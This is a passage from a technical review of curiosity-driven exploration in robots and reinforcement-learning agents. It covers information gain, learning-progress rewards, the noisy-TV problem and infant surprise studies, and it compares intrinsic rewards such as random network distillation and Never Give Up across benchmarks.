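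The researchers used this shortcut on a real seven-joint arm with three objects on a table. After 700 interactions, they gave it objects it had never encountered. About 67 per cent of its actions touched one of them, compared with 17 per cent for random actions and 1 per cent for a policy trained to seek prediction error. The researchers trained the error-seeking policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the two policies differed in training method as well as reward, and disagreement alone does not explain the gap between them. The shortcut also covered only short sequences of actions, because the models could not predict images reliably over many steps.

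### Planning towards surprise

An agent that rewards itself for prediction error learns that an event is surprising only after it happens. It then learns to return to the same place, even though its model may already have learned to predict what happens there. Plan2Explore, introduced by Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, avoids this delay by looking for future surprises inside a world model.

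The method repeats four steps. First, it trains the world model on all stored camera images and actions, so that the model can compress each image into a compact state and predict later states. Second, it trains five small models to predict the next image's features from the current state and an action. Third, it trains an exploration policy on imagined sequences in the world model, with the disagreement among the five models as the reward. Fourth, it runs the policy in the actual environment and stores the new experience.

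Looking several steps ahead changes what the agent does. Suppose the block is in front of the tin. The models' predictions match for moving the block, which brings a reward of 0, but differ for opening the tin, which would bring 1. Squeezing the sponge would bring 0.3 immediately. An agent that considers only the next step squeezes the sponge. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that plans ahead values moving the block at 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it moves the block to reach the tin.

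Sekar and colleagues also explain how disagreement relates to information gain. Let w be the unknown correct settings of the model and h the features of the next image. The expected information gain from action a in state s is

I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see. The second is the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the correct model, which is the part due to chance. For the first toss of the coin under Beta(1,1), the total is 0.693 nats and the part due to chance averages 0.5, which leaves the 0.193 nats in the table. Under Beta(50,50), the total is the same but the part due to chance averages 0.688, which leaves 0.005.

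Plan2Explore assumes that outcomes are equally random everywhere, so the second term is constant and the agent only needs to increase the first. The first term is large when the five predictions are far apart, so the method uses their variance instead. This is a rough substitute, since five networks can represent only a few of the models that would fit the data. If all five make the same mistake, the variance is low and the agent has no reason to investigate.

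To test the method, Sekar and colleagues let simulated robots explore without any task, then gave them a reward function and trained a policy for it entirely inside the world model. Across 20 control tasks, the robots performed nearly as well as an agent that had received the task reward throughout, and better than a version that looked for disagreement only one step beyond its past experience. A simulated cheetah that had explored could use its world model to run backwards and do flips, while one that had practised only running forwards could not.

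### What infants do after a surprise

Infants look longer at events that seem physically impossible, such as a ball passing through a wall. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) studied 110 infants aged 11 months to test whether such events also affect learning. In one version, a toy car rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a solid wall. When the experimenter removed the screen, the car was either in front of the wall or on the far side, as if it had passed through. All the infants had ten seconds to look at the outcome.

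The experimenter then moved the car up and down for 12 seconds while a hidden speaker played a sound, such as a squeak. In the test, the car and a new toy moved together while the sound played again. Infants who had seen the impossible outcome looked more towards the car when they heard the sound, which suggests that they had connected the sound with the car. Infants who had seen the ordinary outcome showed no sign of having learned the connection.

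In one of two control experiments, infants who had seen an impossible event did not look more at the object when they heard an unfamiliar sound, so they were not simply staring at it. In the other, the experimenter taught the sound with a new toy after the impossible event, and the infants did not learn it, so the benefit was limited to the object that had behaved strangely.

In the final experiment, 40 infants had a minute to play with the object from the event and a new toy. They explored both about equally after an ordinary event but preferred the familiar object after an impossible one, so here surprise had a stronger effect than novelty. Infants who had seen the object pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it float in mid-air tended to drop it. Each group had only ten infants, and the dropping result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance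 (p = 0.056).

Similar effects occur in older children and in dogs. Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, found that children aged three to six learned new words after a surprising event but not after a nearly identical ordinary one. Völter, Tomašić and colleagues (2023), in *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*, found that dogs looked longer when a ball did not reappear from behind a screen, and afterwards explored the ball more.

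### Disputes about the infants

The banging and dropping look like small experiments, but there are simpler explanations. Surprise might just make infants more active, or infants might be trying to repeat what they saw. Perez and Feigenson (2022) reasoned in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* that an infant looking for an explanation should stop exploring after receiving one. They showed infants a toy that seemed to pass through a wall, then turned the wall round to show some infants that it was solid and others that it had a large hole. The infants then had 30 seconds with that toy and a new one.

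| What the infants saw | Infants | Extra seconds spent exploring the toy from the event |
|---|---|---|
| The wall stopped the toy | 22 | 0.1 |
| The toy passed a solid wall | 24 | 3.8 |
| The toy passed a wall with a hole | 20 | −1.6 |
| The same, with new infants | 20 | −0.1 |

The preference for the surprising toy disappeared when the infants saw the hole. General excitement doesn't easily explain this, since these infants had looked just as long at the surprising outcome before the wall turned. The prediction error and the improbability at the moment of surprise were the same with or without the hole, but the hole changed how much was left to find out. This suggests that expected information gain, rather than prediction error or improbability, guided the infants' exploration.

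The evidence is not conclusive. In the repeat experiment, the difference from the solid-wall group was borderline (p = 0.05), and the infants who saw the hole took part in separate experiments from those who saw the solid wall. The unusual wall might also have distracted infants from the toy. Perez and Feigenson reply that infants looked about equally long at both walls, and that a longer look predicted less interest in the toy only when the wall had a hole. This relation explained 13 per cent of the differences between infants.

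*Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* offers a simpler account based on variation and selection. An unexpected change may make infants' actions more varied, as it does in rats, and the infants then keep whichever actions prove informative. They would not need to know in advance that banging tests whether something is solid. This account fits much of infants' play, but it has more trouble explaining their different responses to walls and floating objects, unless they had already learned which actions were useful or could learn this within a minute.

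Other critics question this research's reliance on looking times. An impossible event always differs visibly from a possible one, so infants may look longer because of that difference. Paulus (2022) argues that researchers should stop using the method. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) cite the infants' targeted exploration as evidence that a surprise affects more than how long they look.

Brain scans of adults give some support to the defenders. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) showed 49 adults the kind of events used in infant studies. Early visual areas responded about equally to expected and unexpected events, while areas involved in goal-directed attention responded more to unexpected ones. An area involved in physical prediction also responded more to unexpected events, but mainly when an object broke a physical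 rule. The adults' response was therefore not purely visual, but infants could look longer for a different reason.

### The dark-room puzzle

Clark (2018) points out in *A nice surprise?* that people seek out surprising events and often find well-predicted sensations unpleasant. This curiosity seems to contradict theories that the brain works to keep its prediction errors small. An agent with that goal should find a dark, empty room and stay there, because nothing in it would be surprising.

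Proponents of active inference, a theory that explains both perception and action as ways of reducing surprise, have two replies. The first is that an animal expects its bodily needs to be met. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to being well fed, being hungry carries 6.6 bits of surprise, so a room without food soon becomes surprising. Critics object that this merely relabels a desire as a prediction, and that a theorist could explain any behaviour by choosing suitable expectations. The reply also doesn't explain why an animal would leave a dark room that had plenty of food.

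The second reply uses expected free energy. Ordinary free energy measures how badly the agent's beliefs account for what it has observed:

F = D_KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)] − E_q[ln p(o | z)]

The hidden cause of the observation o is z, p(z) is the agent's belief about z before the observation, and q(z) is its belief afterwards. The first term, called complexity, is the information gain. The second, called accuracy, is how well the new beliefs explain the observation. For the first head under Beta(1,1), complexity is 0.193 and accuracy is −0.5, so F is 0.693 nats, which equals the 1 bit of improbability. If the agent updates its beliefs only approximately, F is larger than the improbability.

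To choose actions, the agent minimises a different quantity. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, write it as

G = −D_KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)] − r_ext − H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when actions are more varied. The information gain now has a minus sign, so an agent that makes G small seeks information. Suppose, leaving out the entropy, that a dark room offers a comfort reward of 0.5 and no information, while a lit workshop offers a reward of 0.2 and 0.8 nats of information. G is −0.5 for the dark room and −1.0 for the workshop, so the agent goes to the workshop. Once it has learned most of what the workshop can teach and the information gain has fallen to 0.1, G rises to −0.3 there and the dark room becomes the better choice.

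Tinker and colleagues describe the two uses of the same term as a kind of competition. Learning adjusts the world model so that observations change its beliefs less, while the policy selects actions whose results change them more. The usual version of the theory averages the information gain over possible future observations. Tinker and colleagues instead calculate it after each observation and use it as a reward for their simulated robot, which is also learning to follow spoken-style commands.

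Critics object most to this change of sign. If an agent added up the free energy it expected in the future, information gain would add to the total it is minimising, so the agent would avoid it. Supporters answer that the sign reverses because future observations are still uncertain when the agent chooses an action. Critics reply that the goal of minimising surprise does not require the reversal, so supporters are assuming curiosity instead of explaining it. Clark, who is sympathetic to the general approach, also concludes that a simple rule such as minimising long-term prediction error is not enough to explain human curiosity. He thinks an explanation must include an active search for information, cultural practices, and what evolution has built into the species.

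The dispute makes little practical difference to someone building a robot, because minimizing G is the same as maximizing the sum of r_ext, the information gain and the entropy. This is the usual sum of extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, with a bonus for varied actions. If such a robot learns well, that is evidence that information gain is a useful reward, but not that curiosity follows from a drive to avoid surprise.

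## Unlearnable noise and rewards for learning progress

An agent rewarded for information gain would soon stop watching coin tosses if it could calculate that gain exactly. Few robots can do this, and rewards for prediction error or novelty, which are easier to compute, can keep a robot watching something random for as long as it runs. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that keeps watching static on a television. One remedy is to reward learning progress, which is the rate at which the agent's predictions or skills improve.

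### Why static stays interesting

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and can be removed with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world or the sensors and remains however much data the agent collects.

Suppose the ball rolls 30 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres that nothing in the arm's observations explains. If the arm predicts 20 centimetres, its average squared error is

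E[error²] = (30 − 20)² + 10² = 200

The first term is epistemic and falls to zero once the arm learns the true average. The second is aleatoric and stays at 100. If a television beside the table shows static, nearly all of the arm's error in predicting the screen is aleatoric, so an arm rewarded for error keeps earning reward however long it watches. Average improbability splits the same way, into the expected information gain and a part due to chance, as with the tossed coin.

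Novelty rewards have a similar weakness, because each frame of static differs from every earlier one. The features in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module leave out whatever the agent cannot influence, but this does not help if the agent can turn on the static with a remote control.

Some events are unlearnable even though they aren't random. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that seeks prediction errors and discovers that it can run into a wall. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would require exact knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. Without that knowledge, the robot could keep hitting the wall and never learn to predict the bounce.

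In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much time agents can waste on noise. Their simulated agents started in one corner of a four-room maze and had to reach the opposite corner. In one room, an extra sensor reading took a new random value at every step. One agent received a reward for reaching the goal and a novelty reward from random network distillation. The other was goal-conditioned, meaning it was given a state to reach. It received no reward and headed for states that were similar to the goal in its learned representation. States lost this similarity when visits to them did not lead to the goal.

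The novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, even after it had found the goal. The random reading increased the number of distinguishable states in the maze from 121 to 371. The novelty-seeking agent visited 91 per cent of them and the goal-conditioned agent 36 per cent. Without the noise, the goal-conditioned agent covered slightly more of the maze than the novelty-seeking agent. Both agents still usually reached the goal, so the noise mainly wasted time. The agents used different learning algorithms, so the novelty reward may not account for the whole difference.

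### Paying for improvement

Suppose the arm can watch the television, roll the ball or push the block, and has recorded its prediction error for each activity at two times.

| Activity | Earlier error | Latest error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rolling the ball | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pushing the block | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

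A robot arm rewarded for its latest prediction error watches the static, which stays unpredictable, while an arm rewarded for reducing that error rolls the ball, which it can learn to predict. If its error in predicting the ball later levels off at 0.2, the progress reward falls to zero and the arm moves on, although its predictions are still imperfect.

The idea goes back to the early 1990s. Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, lists four kinds of reward that he and his colleagues built. They rewarded prediction error in 1990, improvement in prediction in 1991 and a form of information gain in 1995. Between 1997 and 2002 they developed a game in which two players each earned a reward by surprising or out-predicting the other. His general formula for improvement is

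r_int = C(old model, h) − C(new model, h)

Here h is everything the agent has observed so far, including the latest observation, and C can be the model's total prediction error on h. Both models have to be tested on the same data, because otherwise the reward would depend on whether the new data happened to be easier. As the history grows, testing both models on all of it becomes slow, so practical versions use only part of it.

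An agent can also learn where to expect progress. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box, even though it has never seen what is inside.

### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues wanted a robot to use learning progress while switching between activities. If the robot compares its latest error with its error a moment ago, it can mistake a switch for progress. When the arm in the example turns from the static to the block, its error falls from 1.0 to 0.05. This looks like progress of 0.95, more than three times its real progress with the ball, although the arm has learned nothing. A robot rewarded this way would concentrate on switching between activities.

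Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within similar situations. The robot has to work out for itself which situations are similar:

1. It stores every experience as a list of numbers that describes what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region contains more than a set number of experiences, the robot splits it in two. It picks one sensor or motor value and a cutting point, chosen so that the outcomes within each half vary as little as possible.
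3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. The robot averages about 25 recent errors and subtracts the result from the same average 15 trials earlier.
4. The robot considers several possible actions and chooses the one that belongs to the region with the most expected progress.

The robot, a dog-like Sony AIBO, was on a baby's play mat with one object it could bite and another it could bash. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite. Five numbers set the details of these movements, such as the angle of the head and the strength of the bash. Its three sensors detected only whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. It had no built-in knowledge that biting works only when it faces the biteable object.

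In one run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot went through a series of activities in an order that nobody had programmed. It first acted at random, then spent a while just moving its head, then had periods of biting in all directions and bashing in all directions. Next it looked around one of the objects, then concentrated on biting the right object, and finally on bashing the right one.

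To find out how typical the order was, the researchers recorded several thousand actions of the real robot, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. In 34 per cent of runs, the robot began with a period of looking and then went from misdirected to well-directed attempts at both biting and bashing. Every run included a period of frequent successful biting, and 78 per cent included a period of frequent successful bashing. The simpler activities usually came first. Looking has two adjustable parameters, biting three and bashing four, so the robot probably made measurable progress on looking sooner.

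The play mat was much simpler than a nursery. The robot waited for the objects to come to rest after each action, so no action depended on the one before. The robot also looked only one action ahead. The experiment shows that a progress reward can lead a robot through a few activities in a sensible order, but it did not test long chains of actions, such as moving a block to reach a tin.

### Choosing goals by progress in competence

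Better predictions do not always bring better skills. A robot arm might learn to predict perfectly that it will drop a tin's lid and still be unable to put the lid on. Competence progress therefore measures how much better the agent is getting at reaching its goals. Baranes and Oudeyer's simulated arms used it to choose which hand positions to practise reaching, which usually worked better than choosing at random.

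Suppose the arm compares its success rates in its last two sets of ten attempts at each goal. It has moved the block to the tray 10 times out of 10 in both sets, and put the lid on the tin 2 times in the first set and 5 times in the second. It has failed at every attempt to balance the ball on the block. Its competence progress is 0 for the tray, 0.3 for the lid and 0 for the balancing, so it practises with the lid.

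According to *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025), CURIOUS, a learning system by Colas and colleagues, prioritises the group of goals with the largest absolute learning progress, both when it practises and when it replays stored experience. It can therefore practise a skill that is getting worse as much as one that is improving.

The agent must attempt each goal repeatedly to measure its progress. With 10,000 goals and 20 attempts at each, it would need 200,000 attempts before it could make its first informed choice of goal. *MAGELLAN* (2025) addresses this in agents built on language models. The agent learns which goals are related, so it can use progress on one goal to estimate progress on others. This performed about as well as a method that relied on groups of goals defined by experts.

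### Learning Progress Monitoring

Deep networks make progress harder to measure because an agent with a camera rarely sees exactly the same image twice. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduces Learning Progress Monitoring, which estimates the earlier error with a second neural network.

The first network, the dynamics model, predicts the next image from the current image and the action. The second, the error model, receives the same inputs and predicts how large the error of the previous version of the dynamics model would have been. After each action, the agent compares the predicted image with the real one, averages the squared error over all the pixels and takes the logarithm. The reward is

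r_int = g(o, a) − log MSE

where g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of the earlier log error for observation o and action a. The agent also stores the new error in a short queue, and it receives no intrinsic reward until the queue is full. At regular intervals, it updates the dynamics model on its stored experience and the error model on the errors in the queue. Those errors all come from before the update, so the error model learns how well the old version predicted.

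For the ball, the reward is log 0.8 − log 0.5 = 0.47. The logarithm makes the reward depend on the proportional improvement, so a drop in error from 0.08 to 0.05 would give the same reward. For the static, the error model learns to predict an error of about 1.0. A frame with an error of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.11, and one with an error of 1.1 gives −0.10, so the rewards for watching static roughly cancel out.

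The paper relates this reward to information gain under two main assumptions. One is that the probability of the data D under model settings θ depends only on the mean squared error:

log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant, with c > 0

The other is that the updated model fits the data at least as well as the models the agent considers possible do on average, weighted by its beliefs after seeing the data. The best-fitting model always meets this condition. It then follows that

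r_int ≥ (1/c) × information gain

If the information gain is zero, so is the reward. The converse also holds if models with different errors always assign different probabilities to the data. Averaging over earlier models matters because comparing with a single earlier model that happened to predict well could give a negative reward for an informative observation.

The paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality only sets a lower bound on the reward, so one observation could bring more reward than another but less information. The proof also averages over possible models, whereas the program's error model averages over recent observations. The support for the method therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

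In a simulated maze with 2,176 places to visit, Learning Progress Monitoring covered more places than any other method tested when there was noise. It reached 1,434 places when one wall showed flickering pixels, and 1,340 when a random photograph replaced the camera image whenever the agent stood still. Without noise, a method that rewards novelty within each episode reached slightly more places, 1,276 compared with about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring.

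A second test measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed a simulated car reached on a hill. In the noisy version, the agent could also take an action that froze the car and produced random readings.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 90.9% | 12.8% |
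| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage to noise, but without noise it did clearly worse than disagreement. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was small compared with the variation between its five runs.

In Atari games, the method scored highest in four of six comparisons. Adding random photographs to *Space Invaders* lowered its score by only 3.9 per cent, while the method that was best without noise scored zero. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it earned a meaningful score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

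### Subtracting the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a more ambitious reward, the improvement of the world model on everything the agent has seen so far. Calculating this at every step would be too slow, but the sum simplifies. Suppose the error for one push of the ball falls from 0.8 to 0.6, then to 0.4 and finally to 0.2. The three improvements add up to 0.6, which is simply the first error minus the last. If the agent does not discount later rewards, it can therefore use

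r_int = current error − final error

The final error is unknown during training, so a third component, a network called the critic, estimates it by learning to predict the error left after each update of the world model. For static, this estimate soon matches the current error and the reward vanishes. The critic can learn this quickly because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict, not what will happen.

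Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half had a fixed pattern, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the world model's average error on the learnable half.

| Reward | Error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, from the patterns | 6.84 |
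| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Progress after a single update | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, from the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Current error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The two results for random network distillation show how much the choice of features matters, because random patterns always look new, while a position becomes familiar even if the pattern there keeps changing. Random movement was hard to beat because the grid had no obstacles. The critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5 per cent of the true noise level after only 400 steps.

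The comparison did not include Learning Progress Monitoring or the averaged progress that Oudeyer and colleagues used, so it doesn't show that the critic is better than either. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only in this grid, where the world model did not have to interpret camera images.

### Measuring progress without retraining

All these methods have to keep updating a model to find out whether it has improved. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked whether in-context learning could replace these updates. An in-context learner is a network, trained in advance on many environments, that adapts its predictions to the observations in its input without changing its weights. A program can measure how much the network learned from an observation by hiding it and checking how much worse the network predicts all later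 observations.

Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions matches information gain in every environment. For example, if the program hides where the ball was a moment ago, the network predicts the ball's next position less accurately, even if the hidden observation taught it nothing about how balls roll.

The problem disappears if the result of each action does not depend on the previous state, as when a table returns to its starting arrangement after every push. The reward then approaches the true information gain as the sequence of later observations grows. The researchers confirmed this in three tasks, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. Without noise, a policy trained to seek improbable observations did nearly as well as one trained directly on the task. When one colour in each game produced random feedback, that policy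 did worse than random guessing, while policies trained on progress rewards still did well. The guarantee does not apply to most embodied agents, because the results of their actions depend on the previous state, as when a robot leaves the ball wherever it stops.

### Do people follow learning progress?

People sometimes choose what to practise in a similar way. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 adults guessed which of two foods cartoon monsters liked. Three of the four monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random preferences. After practising with each family, participants made 250 guesses, choosing a family before each one. About half were told to learn as much as possible for a test, and the others could choose as they liked.

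The researchers modelled the attraction of each family as

U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 attempts, and LP is the change between the earlier and later parts of those attempts. The weights w_PC and w_LP differ from person to person. This model explained the choices of more than 70 per cent of participants better than models with only one of the two terms. People therefore seemed to respond both to how well they were doing and to whether they were improving.

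Among people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly chose families on which they did badly. Fast learners also have more progress to follow, so this does not prove that following progress caused the better results. The group that was told to learn did learn more on average, but it also chose the random family 37 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent in the other group.

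Other tasks support the general finding. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues), adults stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress there, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found the same two influences in 102 four-year-olds who were guessing where characters would hide. People do not seem to rely on progress alone, which may be sensible given its weaknesses.

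### When progress misleads

Progress is a difference between two uncertain measurements, so it is noisier than either. If the errors on single trials have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two trials has a standard deviation of 1.41, which would hide the ball's real progress of 0.3. This is probably why rewarding progress after a single update did worse than random movement in Bhaskara and Wang's grid. Comparing averages of 25 errors taken 15 trials apart, as in the Playground Experiment, reduces the standard deviation to 0.22, but the robot then needs 40 trials in a region for a full estimate.

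Forgetting can make old material rewarding again. Suppose the arm has reduced its error for the ball to 0.2. It then practises with the sponge, which overwrites part of what its network had learned and raises the error for the ball to 0.6. When the arm returns to the ball, it can earn a reward of 0.4 for relearning what it forgot. It receives no penalty for the earlier rise in error, because that happened while it was practising with the sponge. The arm could repeat this cycle indefinitely. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region a separate predictor partly to prevent such forgetting.

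Relearning is useful, however, if the arm will need the skill, and rewarding only improvement has the opposite fault. While a skill is getting worse, its progress is negative, so the robot avoids the skill when it most needs practice. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for ignoring the sign of progress, as CURIOUS does. But this brings back part of the noisy-TV problem, because ups and downs in the error for static cancel out only if they keep their signs. With a standard deviation of 0.22, their average absolute size is about 0.18, so static would seem to offer more than half as much progress as the ball.

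The hardest cases are skills that show no improvement until the agent has practised for a long time. If the arm needs 500 attempts before it first gets the lid onto the tin, its success rate and competence progress are both zero until then. After 100 attempts, the task looks the same as an impossible one. Curiosity-Critic can fail in the same way, because its critic learns from the errors that remain after each update. If those errors stay high for long enough, the critic will treat them as noise.

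A designer can sometimes avoid this by choosing a finer measure. The distance between the lid and the rim of the tin may start to shrink long before the first success, so a robot that tracks this distance can detect progress and keep practising. If the robot sometimes chooses tasks at random, it may also return to one it has abandoned, perhaps after other practice has made that task easier.

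## What agents driven by novelty and surprise have learned

An agent that explores without a task has no task score, so researchers judge its learning by counting the states it reached, checking the accuracy of its world model, or testing it on tasks that did not guide its exploration. The same agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### How researchers score exploration

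State coverage is the share of possible states that an agent has reached. A robot's position can take any value within a range, so researchers divide the range into bins and count the bins the robot has entered. *METRA* (2023) uses two such counts. The first includes every bin the agent entered during training, and the second includes only the bins its current policy reaches in a test. A bin that the agent entered once by chance but can't reach again adds only to the first count.

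The bins also have to leave out noise. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) counts rooms instead of observations, because one room can produce many different observations. In the maze with the noisy room, most of the states the novelty-seeking agent covered differed only in a random reading.

Even without noise, a coverage count can fail to reflect what an agent has learned about objects. Suppose the space above the arm's table is divided into 1,000 small cubes. One arm moves its gripper through 900 of them (90 per cent) without touching anything. Another enters only 200 (20 per cent) but opens the tin and drops the ball inside. The second arm has learned far more about the objects despite its lower coverage. The designer could include the lid's position in the count, but would first have to decide that the lid matters.

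Testing the world model avoids this problem, but researchers must then choose which predictions to test. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared world models that predict camera images for a physical robot arm. Three of the models were each trained on six hours of data: people demonstrating tasks, people playing freely with the objects by remote control, or the robot playing unattended. When the arm fumbled an object, the model trained on human play generally predicted more realistic images than the model trained on demonstrations. But human play gave the worst results when the researchers used world models to predict how often 18 robot policies would succeed. They suggest that the variety in human play did not match how the policies behave.

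Testing an agent on tasks revealed after it has explored comes closest to measuring what exploration is for. The agent can train a policy inside its world model and attempt the task immediately, or it can practise in the environment first. Keller and colleagues favour these tests and treat coverage as a useful proxy that doesn't specify what an agent should learn.

### Twenty-four rewards in one framework

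The study compares 24 intrinsic rewards entirely in simulation. Nine are curiosity rewards, most of them based on prediction errors or on disagreement among models. These nine include two novelty rewards, random network distillation and Never Give Up. Four are entropy rewards, which favour rarely visited states. The other eleven are competency rewards, which favour actions or skills with distinguishable results, and include several versions of empowerment.

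All the agents used the DreamerV3 framework, and only the intrinsic reward guided their exploration. A separate component learned to predict the task's reward and trained a task policy inside the world model. It did not affect the exploration or the world model, so the agent had never tried to do the task in the environment before its first test.

The first tests were 25 body-control tasks, such as making a simulated walker stand or run. The agents sensed their joints directly and explored for a million steps. Many methods matched an agent trained on the tasks themselves. The summary score leaves out the best and worst quarters of the tasks, so a method could score 100 per cent without succeeding at every task.

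The second environment was Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Here the agents saw only images and explored for five million steps. The best method reached 51 per cent of the task-trained agent's score. A reward for plain prediction error did particularly well. Many entropy and competency rewards brought no benefit, although they had beaten random movement in body control.

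Further practice made the advantage of exploration clearer. Keller and colleagues kept each agent's world model and stored experience, discarded its task policy, and gave it 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax. The agent that had explored with Never Give Up then scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well.

That comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those included, exploring first took 5.5 million steps to reach a score on a single task that direct training reached in 3.1 million. If the agent could reuse its model and save the same 2.6 million steps on every new task, exploring first would take fewer steps in total by the second task.

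Results were more mixed for a simulated arm in a kitchen. An agent using random network distillation succeeded at the microwave task in every test, but none of the 24 methods succeeded with the hinged cabinet, and only one ever succeeded with the bottom burner.

### Why the rankings changed

The difference between body control and Craftax probably isn't only due to the use of images, because the best exploring agents still did about as well as task-trained ones when the simulated walker used images instead of joint sensors. In body control, the same physics applies at every moment, so almost any movement provides useful experience. Craftax has long chains of requirements, such as needing wood and a table to make a wooden pickaxe, then using that pickaxe to collect the stone for a better one. Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up does well there because its two memories track recent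 and lifelong novelty, which the world model's own memory does not do.

The ranking also depended on how the world model represented observations. The researchers compared DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct each image, with two versions that learn compressed descriptions without reconstructing the image. In Craftax, curiosity and entropy rewards worked best with reconstruction, while competency rewards worked better without it. Competency rewards did badly with images in general. They depend on estimates of how easily the results of different skills can be told apart, and the researchers suspect these estimates become unreliable when each observation contains thousands of pixels.

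More complicated rewards were not consistently better. The table shows how much higher, after the same amount of task practice, agents scored than agents trained from scratch. The differences are percentages of a task-trained agent's score, averaged over nine combinations of environment, sensors and world model.

| Simpler reward | Gain | More elaborate relative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in the world model's own features | 17.7% | Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 12.8% |
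| Disagreement among models | 19.8% | Conditional information gain | 10.7% |
| Random network distillation | 20.1% | Never Give Up | 23.8% |
| Distance to nearest stored states | −1.7% | Proto-RL, which also learns typical states | 25.8% |

DreamerV3's features worked well enough without the special ones that the Intrinsic Curiosity Module learns, but distance-based novelty was of no use until the agent had good features in which to measure distance. Curiosity was the strongest family overall, although Proto-RL, an entropy reward, has the highest average in the table.

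The amount of practice inside the world model also affected the results. For the walker, more practice improved both the first test and later learning. In Craftax, increasing it from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the first test but made the agent worse at learning from real play afterwards. This may be because the world model predicts familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a policy that trains in it for too long becomes committed to what the model already contains.

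The researchers also changed many of the 24 rewards to fit them all into one framework, so the rankings include adapted versions. For instance, when the agent trains inside its world model, the episodic memory of Never Give Up covers at most 15 imagined steps, whereas the original covered the whole episode. A low rank might therefore be due to the adaptation.

### Learning to see by moving

A robot can also explore to improve its vision. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms watched by a fixed camera. A vision network compressed each image and then reconstructed it from the compressed version. A world model predicted the next compressed image from the current one and the arm's action. Using an arm with a human-like hand, the researchers compared five ways of collecting images. After ten million steps, they measured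 the reconstruction error on 3,000 images of the arm in random positions.

| How the arm chose its movements | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.08 |
| Visual curiosity: reward for images that are hard to reconstruct | 3.24 |
| Reward for the world model's prediction error | 3.12 |
| Both rewards | 3.02 |
| Both rewards, with prediction error corrected for its expected size | 2.77 |

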